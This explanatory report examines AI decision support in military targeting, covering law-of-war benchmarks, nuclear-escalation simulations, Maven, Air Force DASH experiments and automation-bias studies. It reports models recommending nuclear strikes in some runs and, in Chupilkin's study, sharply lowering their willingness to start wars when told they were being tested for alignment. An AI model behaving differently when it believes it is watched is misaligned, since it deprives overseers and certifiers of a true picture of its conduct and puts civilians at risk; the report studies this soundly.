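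Ignorance of the law does not seem to explain the civilian strikes. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from about 81% to 95%, and GPT-4o tied for first. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but a model can evidently pick the right rule in an exam and then break it in a simulation where nobody has asked about rules.

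Newer models do better, at least with good information. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the situations where a legal limit applied, and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%. Three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%. Most violations occurred because a model failed to notice that a legal limit applied. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised compliance by about four percentage points on average.

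Li and colleagues then removed or contradicted parts of the intelligence. On their 0-to-1 scale of decision quality, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the information, and to 0.52 when they removed 60%. When they replaced 40% with conflicting reports, it fell to 0.48. When information was missing, the models tended to simplify the problem, for instance by comparing troop numbers, instead of asking for more information or advising caution. When reports conflicted, they often picked one and ignored the rest. Three of the tested models did the scoring, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the scores are better for comparing conditions than as exact grades.

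An adviser should also give the same answer to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models each of 9,514 prompts five times. On the prompts about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An officer who asks only once will not see this variation. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these prompts and the most likely to recommend using a nuclear weapon, though it did so in only 1.9% of answers. The study has no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much.

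Even the language of the prompt can change a system's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, set up a game in which a nuclear-armed country was already winning and its opponent could not retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of 30 runs in English and in none of 30 in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs in either language. The prompt told the models to win and did not mention civilians, so the rates mean little on their own. Still, the military facts were the same in both languages, and a commander would not expect translation to change the advice.

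In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that this was a test of alignment with human values. Every model's average dropped. The chance of success had been the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models, but with the added sentence civilian deaths became the strongest for 12. This does not prove that any model was deceptive, but a force that certifies a model using an obvious test may be measuring behaviour it will not get in use.

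### Five remedies and the evidence for them

Probasco and colleagues recommend five measures, all concerning people and organisations rather than software. They support these measures mainly by comparison with existing military practice, and cite no trial in which any of them reduced errors with a decision-support system.

Commanders should first set criteria for when and where a system may be used, and be ready to withdraw it when conditions change. Armed forces already adjust rules of engagement in this way. *WARBENCH* gives some support to this approach because it found that performance falls under conditions that staff can recognise. A commander could, for example, suspend a model's target recommendations whenever intelligence reports conflict. Such a rule is hard to keep when the pressure is greatest, and press reports say that Israel relaxed its checks on the Lavender targeting system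 after October 2023.

Operators should also qualify before they use a system, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal decisions. The precedent is a training programme at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which Probasco and colleagues call an early leader, though they report no results. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. Its experiment compares West Point cadets with civilians of similar age and education, which can show whether future officers respond differently to AI advice, but not whether a course on a particular system helps them.

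The third measure is to certify whole units, frequently or even continuously, because certifying individuals is not enough if their unit is badly organised. Based on the simulations, examiners should repeat each question, vary its wording, include missing and false intelligence, and avoid announcing that it is a test. They should also examine the system as the unit has set it up, which Jensen and colleagues warn may behave differently from the underlying model. Chupilkin notes that suppliers can change a commercial model without notice, so a unit could lose the basis for its certificate without having done anything.

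The fourth proposal is an AI safety officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who already oversee weapons and workplace safety. According to CSET's summary, the 2025 version calls this person a Responsible AI Officer, who would spread knowledge, report problems to higher authority and help reduce risks. This proposal has the least direct evidence. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether the officer could stop people using a faulty system, a power the summary does not mention.

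Finally, units should record incidents and harms and share the records with developers and other users. Probasco and colleagues want some of these reports published, partly so that a rival state does not mistake a malfunction for an attack. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office was still working out a reporting process, and Senator Kelly's bill would create a central store of reports.

Good records could supply the figures missing from the example of the invented district, but only if they covered the flags that analysts rejected as well as the strikes that went wrong. They would also need to include who the flagged people really were, which can be impossible to establish after a strike. If a unit counts everyone it kills as a combatant unless someone proves otherwise, its records will make the system look far more accurate than it is.

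## How do people and AI systems share the work of targeting?

How hard it is for an officer to question a recommendation depends on how much of the work the software has already done. Militaries call this sharing of work human-machine teaming. The Atlantic Council's *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023) divides a team into the people, the machine, their interactions and the display they use to interact. It counts software as a teammate, as well as physical machines such as drones. A team's success depends on how well the people and the machine perform together, so an accurate program can still be part of a bad team if its users misread the display or have no time to look at it.

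### Filter, adviser, critic and executor

AI can play four different roles in such a team, and one product can play several of them.

When AI is used as a filter, it picks out what people should look at. Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, started this way because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. The best argument for a filter is that without one, nobody would look at most of this material.

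When AI is used as an adviser, it proposes options and a person chooses among them. Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested tools that suggest which aircraft and weapon to send against a target, or that draft a whole plan of attack.

With a critic, the person produces the plan and the software looks for weaknesses in it. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme of this kind called REASON in January 2023. Its software reads an analyst's report, points out sources the analyst missed and suggests improvements. REASON deals with intelligence reports, not strike plans, but much of a target file is intelligence. A similar program could flag that nobody had compared the lorries at the railway shed with grain deliveries in earlier years.

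When AI acts as an executor, it carries out a task that a person has set. Several countries are developing "loyal wingman" aircraft, uncrewed planes that fly ahead of a crewed fighter to scout, jam radar, strike or draw fire, while the fighter's pilot gives them their tasks. The US Air Force has also modified F-16 fighters so that AI agents can fly them, and it began piloted flights and autonomy tests in 2026, according to *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026). According to reports cited in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), Ukrainian forces already use loitering munitions (drones that can wait in the air before diving onto a target) that complete the last stage of an attack without human approval.

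### Rating each stage separately

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a widely used way to compare systems in which people and machines share work. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

A ten-point scale describes how far a computer takes over the decision itself. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves (a human in the loop), and at level 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it in time (a human on the loop). From level 7 it acts first and may or may not report afterwards, and at level 10 it decides and acts without any human input.

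Dividing the work into four stages also reveals differences between arrangements that look alike at the moment of approval. An analyst in one headquarters may find the shed in raw satellite images and work out what it holds, while software does both tasks in another.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens say designers should judge automation first by how it affects people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by its reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

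Bode links the scheme to a tradition of lists that set out what people do better and what machines do better. Giving a task to a machine creates new human weaknesses, such as the wandering attention of people whose job is to monitor, but such lists suggest that it simply removes one. This criticism seems a little unfair to the 2000 paper, which warns that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. But the stages do affect one another, as the earlier examples of filtered target lists showed. Bode calls the result "distributed agency", meaning that the choice comes out of the interaction between people and machines and belongs wholly to neither.

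### The Maven Smart System, step by step

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven and is built mainly by the data company Palantir. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Based on the growth rate Palantir claims, CSIS estimates that the system now has about 80,000.

Maven's inputs include drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted signals and documents, and the positions of friendly forces and civilians. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Before Maven, staff assembled much of this by hand, sometimes from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, says they spent 97% of their time collecting the data and 3% analysing it.

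The targeting software displays its information on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target in a video feed or satellite picture, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. When a user selects a target, the software lists the weapons and aircraft within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process once took eight or nine separate systems.

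In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, "a user" does all of this, but military practice involves more people. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed, in which the software passes a strike request to the chain of command for approval. The display also changes with the user's role and security clearance, so a unit could reserve the approval step for officers with target engagement authority.

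Large language models, added later, let analysts question the system in ordinary language. Palantir's tools also let users analyse their own documents and build assistants for particular jobs. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible responses. An anonymous official at the same agency credited the language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

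Adding a language model changes what the analyst has to check. Anyone can look at an image and see whether a yellow box contains a lorry. But no single image can confirm a statement that lorry movements over six weeks suggest a rocket unit is preparing to move, so the analyst has to go back through the detections to check it. The language model thus changes the system from a filter into a source of advice about the enemy's intentions, which are much harder to verify than the presence of a lorry.

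CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment. It gives figures on speed and staffing to support the claim of faster decisions, but no error rates to show that rigour and judgment are maintained.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the 18th Airborne Corps practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, assigning them to units and firing. The exercises began with simple simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 staff, and many regard it as the most efficient in American history.

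Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The brief covers how the corps built the software and deliberately leaves out details of how the system works. It does not define "performance" or explain how anyone measured it. The nearest clue is that General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency. This probably means something like the number of targets a cell could handle in a given time.

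A comparison of efficiency does not measure how often either cell misidentified a target, how closely anyone examined the evidence, or how many civilians a strike would have harmed. The exercises used practice targets, which put no civilians at risk, while the 2003 cell worked in a real war against an enemy who hid, and with older sensors and networks. Some of the improvement would therefore have come without AI. Engineers from the software companies also worked beside the 20 soldiers during exercises. The saving in labour is so large that it would remain after most of these corrections, but there is much less evidence for the quality of the decisions.

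The corps's leaders hoped to go further and reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. If a cell of 20 people divided these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Probasco's account of how soldiers learned to use the software is more encouraging than the headline figure. At first they doubted that it worked at all. Later they used it selectively and switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. On one occasion they traced a decline to changing weather and worked with the developers to fix it. In doing so they followed the rule against treating the system as an oracle, and they could do this because they knew roughly what the right answer looked like.

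### Maven in the Iran war

The war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was Maven's largest public test. US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the system. After three weeks, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures quoted by Al-Monitor (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

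Press accounts say that Maven both filters data and makes recommendations. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas from May, cites several sources familiar with the operations who said that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag possible targets for commanders. According to The Decoder, the *Washington Post* reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder also cites a *Guardian* report that the system recommended weapons, based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

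If the report is right, the legal function is the most troubling of these, because legal review is no longer an independent check if the software that nominated the shed also drafts the argument that attacking it is lawful.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Nothing in these accounts contradicts him. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed, and nobody can tell from target counts how much the software contributed, since planners may have prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that people without privileged access can rarely establish what such a system did in a particular attack. AI's part in the strike on a school in Minab, for example, remains disputed.

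The war also suggests that software may not reduce the total number of people needed for targeting, even if 20 can now do work that once took 2,000. Kurilla, who later led Central Command, said the command had built a system that could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours. According to Lyngaas, the growth in data meant more people were needed to review and approve possible targets. Software reduces the labour for each target, but if commanders respond by striking ten times as many, the total work of checking them may not fall. Defense One (2026) warned in March that the Pentagon's push for speed threatened to overwhelm the planners who validate the data.

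A larger number of strikes does not mean that a campaign is succeeding. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI targeting systems mainly generate as many high-value targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused this with the separate question of whether hitting more targets brings victory.

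Claims that military AI protects civilians need evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American experiments with military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the technology's introduction, but this does not prove that AI caused the increase.

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's Delta system shows soldiers a shared map of enemy positions on a laptop, tablet or phone. Drone crews, sensors, satellites and other units all contribute to the map, and AI helps by flagging vehicles in drone video. Delta began as a project of volunteers and soldiers, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry later took it over.

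Delta mainly shares information among units. People near the front, who may have watched the target themselves, still do much of the analysis and make most of the decisions about what to attack. In Maven, software does more of that work by ranking targets and pairing them with weapons. The two systems differ in emphasis, since Maven also shares information widely and Delta has gained more functions for planning and tasking.

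A shared map can mislead people by making one sighting look like several. Suppose a drone crew glimpses a lorry and marks a railway shed as a rocket store, and two other units see the mark and repeat it in their own reports. An artillery officer now has three reports based on one sighting. The officer has to ask who first saw the target, when, and how, and the map can help only if it records this information with each mark.

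### The Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures on human-machine teaming than any other service. The figures come from a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies and an Air Force team build tools for one part of battle management, which means directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. Military crews then try the tools in simulated combat.

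| Experiment | Task | People without AI | With the AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options; accuracy "on par" with people |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a full course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in one chain | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Five or six taskings in the same time, according to one officer |

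The times and option counts for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The official release, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), gives a higher figure, saying that the AI tools produced 30 times as many options as people did. It also says that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

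That is around 300 solutions per problem, far more than a crew can read. According to the release, a single adjustment would also have raised one algorithm's rate of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a list of 300 would contain 90 invalid options, and at 90% it would still contain 30. Generating options this fast helps only if there is a reliable way to narrow them down, and if software does that too, the crew has to trust that software as well.

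General Claude said that not all the options were viable. For example, a tool might propose an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block its seeker. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) attributed some inaccurate decisions to the organisers' failure to give the software weather data. A person would have considered the weather without being told to. Developers can fix this fault by adding the data, but only if they think of it, and an experienced officer may not realise that they need to be told.

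DASH 3 produced the most impressive results: the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, against 48% for people, according to Henley's official article *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose unfamiliar problems that mixed air, sea, space and electronic warfare, and deliberately put the crews under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people tended to forget under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted all the data and rewritten the guidance so that its software could use them.

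Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operations, and drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fairer test would have used the best human crew, or a crew planning the kind of air mission it had trained for. Even so, a gap of 49 points is large, and staff in real wars do face unfamiliar problems, fatigue and too many documents.

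A bigger limitation is that the 97% describes the software's plans, not the team's decisions. A crew that accepted every plan would match that rate, and a crew that rejected good plans and kept bad ones would do worse than the software alone. The published results don't include how often people caught the other 3%. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point, which suggests she was still doing some of the planning herself.

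The 2026 MASH experiment linked three tools from different developers. The first identified objects, the second matched them with weapons and the third drafted plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported Captain Adam Sochia's estimate that his team could complete five or six taskings in the time it used to need for one. Analysis of the data was still under way, and the Air Force had released no error rates. Error rates matter more in a chain, because later tools build on earlier mistakes. If each tool were right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes that nobody corrected, the chain would be right about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of a later sprint, reports that a well-designed team can free up operators' attention, but gives no figures for speed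 or errors.

### What each arrangement asks of the person

The four-stage scheme gives a rough comparison of these systems.

| System | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASON | Low: suggests missed sources | Medium: comments on a finished draft | None | None |
| Delta | High: pools reports from many units | Medium: flags vehicles in video | Low: leaves most choices to units | Low |
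| DASH 3 tools | Low: people prepared the data | High: weighs risk, fuel, time and routes | Medium: lists options | None |
| Maven | High: merges many feeds | High: labels objects, finds patterns | Medium: ranks targets and weapons | Medium: sends an order after approval |
| Loyal wingman | High: uses its own sensors | High | Medium: the pilot sets the task | High: flies the mission |

People who work with a filter need to remember that unmarked footage still shows ordinary activity. An analyst who sees only yellow boxes gradually stops seeing ordinary traffic and loses the sense of what is normal for a particular road. An analyst with that sense would know that lorries visit the shed every autumn. Regularly looking at a sample of unmarked footage would help to preserve it, but would take up some of the time the filter saved.

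When software acts as an adviser, a person judges the options it proposes. This is faster than devising them because it is easier, but an officer who never drafts a plan may become worse at noticing what is missing from one. A crew could sketch its own plan before looking at the software's list. This would take longer, but the delay hardly matters for a strike planned days ahead.

Using AI as a critic protects people's skills best, because they still do the work themselves. It also saves the least time, and people may write carelessly if they expect the software to catch their mistakes, or they can ignore good criticism. These drawbacks seem small compared with those of the other arrangements, so it is a pity that armed forces have put much more effort into filters and advisers. For a proposed strike, the most useful software might be a program that only looks for reasons why the target is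 not what it seems.

When an AI system acts as the executor, the person has to watch for long periods and then intervene within seconds. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that operators who take over only when a machine fails get little practice at the task, yet have to perform it when conditions are at their worst. A pilot directing several uncrewed aircraft may also lose track of what each one is doing, and so find it hard to correct one when needed.

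All four arrangements depend on people trusting the software about as much as its reliability justifies. Henley presents the growth of trust during DASH 3 as a success, but more trust is better only if the software is reliable enough to justify it. Trust can also be too low. The War Zone describes an earlier test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a pilot, convinced that an AI assistant would endanger him, switched it off before it could help. Rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion. An observer would need a record of the software's accuracy to tell it apart from the sensible decision of soldiers in Scarlet Dragon to switch off failing algorithms. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents.

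The Air Force's experiments could not have detected any loss of skill, since each lasted two weeks and the participants had learned their jobs without the tools. The soldiers in Scarlet Dragon had also learned theirs without them. Their successors may never have targeted anything without Maven, and would have less to compare its answers with. Senator Kelly's proposal to test operators regularly on manual identification would address this for individuals, but it would not replace the staff who had been cut. If a corps keeps only 20 people in its targeting cell and an enemy disables the software, the corps will have far fewer people than the manual method needs.

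## How often do people catch a system's mistakes?

The best evidence on how often people catch a system's mistakes comes from experiments. Researchers give people a computer's advice, make some of it wrong on purpose, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. Fewer than one in ten followed it in some studies and about two-thirds in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how easily people could check the advice against something else.

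Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss something because the machine did not flag it. Algorithm aversion leads to a third, in which people reject sound advice. Few experiments measure all three.

### False instructions and missed warnings

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 students flew a basic simulator, half of them with a computer that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were always accurate, and told the students with the computer that it was highly reliable but could be wrong.

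Students with the computer missed 41% of the events that the gauges showed but the computer failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. When the computer gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it 65% of the time.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment, gives more detail. Each student faced 100 events, and the computer failed on 12 of them, six times by staying silent and six times by giving a false instruction. Only one student resisted all six false instructions, and 23% obeyed every one. A person can doubt a machine in general and still not check it in a particular case. These students guessed on average that the computer was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick throughout, so checking the gauges took attention away from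 that task.

The students with the computer nevertheless did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the others. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the computer was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. That is a good result if every event matters equally, but it might not be in targeting, because the few events on which the system fails could be the ones where civilians die.

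Professional pilots also acted on a false warning in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to Aviation Today. The warning display reported an engine fire that did not exist. The pilots had just been reminded that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. They then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. The pilots described the right procedure but had not followed it, which is a reason for caution about any study that only asks officers how they would treat a machine's advice.

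### Changing an answer after advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to military work. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy by comparing features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail.

People completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and the image hid some of the features. In each real round, they first gave an answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from what the survey called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey varied at random whether the advice was right. It also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

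People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored everyone on how much they knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

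These differences are modest, and few people were at the top end of the scale. The average score was 0.23 out of 1, and about three-quarters of people scored below 0.31. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. There is better evidence that knowledge helps among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. For those with little AI background, about half the changes that mattered turned a wrong answer into a right one, which is no better than chance. For those with the most, nearly 70% did. However, people who know about AI probably differ from others in other ways too.

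### What the West Point figures mean

*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated this survey in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 earlier respondents aged 25 or under who had attended university. The analysis of mistakes used only the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
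|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where that advice was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows describe the same behaviour, but the second includes the rounds in which the AI's advice was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. Those were about half of all rounds, and leaving them out, as the third row does, roughly doubles the rate. The figures in the third row also come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and AI background. They are closer to what a commander would want to know, which is how often people accept a wrong recommendation. Even these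 figures are probably too low, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them and so had nothing to change.

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, but whether the adviser was a human or an AI made no significant difference.

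The figure of about 45% for rejecting correct advice is harder to believe. *What is Human in Judgment?* describes its count as covering rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The count contains 516, so it seems to include every round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who answered correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The true rate could be far below 45%, so the paper's finding that both groups were more prone to aversion than to bias is not secure.

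There are other reasons to be cautious about the cadets' success. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The task was simple, and participants could match the features against a guide. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI chatbots in between. The public's practice score of 52% suggests that many of them were guessing, since there were only two possible answers. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but the adjustment cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from that of the kind of person who goes there.

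The survey also did not test whether people notice a problem that the system fails to flag. When people received no advice, they had no chance to revise their answer, so the survey could not measure how often they miss such problems. Skitka's students missed them 41% of the time. These misses matter in targeting, where software may fail to flag that a building is a clinic and the officer would see nothing on the screen to question.

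### Evidence that people can see for themselves

People defer much more when they have nothing to check the advice against. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare, with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

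When the robot disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. Its disagreement also lowered their accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41.3%, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's introduction had included a warning that it could be wrong, and the experimenters had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

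The symbol had disappeared, so participants had only a weak memory to compare with the robot's answer, and nobody told them afterwards who had been right. In that position, they had reason to defer if they believed the robot was better at the task. Participants in the second experiment did believe this, rating the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, but they were wrong to believe it without evidence. The result is also limited because the participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to resemble real target identification. Participants did show some caution, since they were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy".

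An Australian experiment found almost the opposite. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put 81 officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 short films in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon in some and a phone or camera in others, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

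So neither wrong nor correct labels detectably changed how often the cadets decided correctly. In one set of films, cadets were more likely to decide wrongly when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. A correct label should have helped them avoid this error, but apparently it did not. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted what they saw themselves, and that a warning at the start about inaccurate labels may have led them to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

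People in both experiments knew that the machine could be wrong, so a warning does not explain the difference. The Australian cadets could look at the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had nothing left to look at. A commander asked to approve a strike on the railway shed is more like Holbrook's participants if the screen shows only a summary and a score of 0.94. The analyst who has the satellite images is more like the cadets, but with forty other sheds to review, an analyst may have no more attention to spare than Skitka's students did.

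Some targeting questions have no answer that anyone could check, such as how many soldiers' lives to risk to spare civilians. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. They then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. About half changed their choice when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians. The robot and the human had practically the same effect.

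The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of the 30 cadets who had moved the first time moved again. Just over half of the 30 ended up where they had started. No group answered the question three times without advice, so some of this movement may have come from being asked again. But the result suggests that a recommendation on the screen, or even the order of two recommendations, can shift many people's judgments about proportionality.

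### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The largest military experiment so far found aversion to AI recommendations, whereas most legal writing expects bias towards them. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who conducted the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate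 recommendations more thoughtfully.

Shereshevsky uses this study to criticise lawyers and ethicists who assume that officers will rubber-stamp whatever the software proposes. The criticism is fair, because many of them assert this without evidence and they tend to overlook research showing that people often distrust machines when the stakes are high. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

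A lower approval rate shows that people were more reluctant to approve strikes, but not that they were better at telling good targets from bad ones. An officer who rejects one in three AI recommendations at random has a lower approval rate than one who accepts them all, but is no better at identifying the mistakes. Similarly, if the extra detail made people readier to approve the strikes the software recommended, that was an improvement only if the strikes were sound. Survey respondents also know that nobody will die and that researchers will read their answers. Officers in a war, working through a list of targets under time pressure, may behave quite differently.

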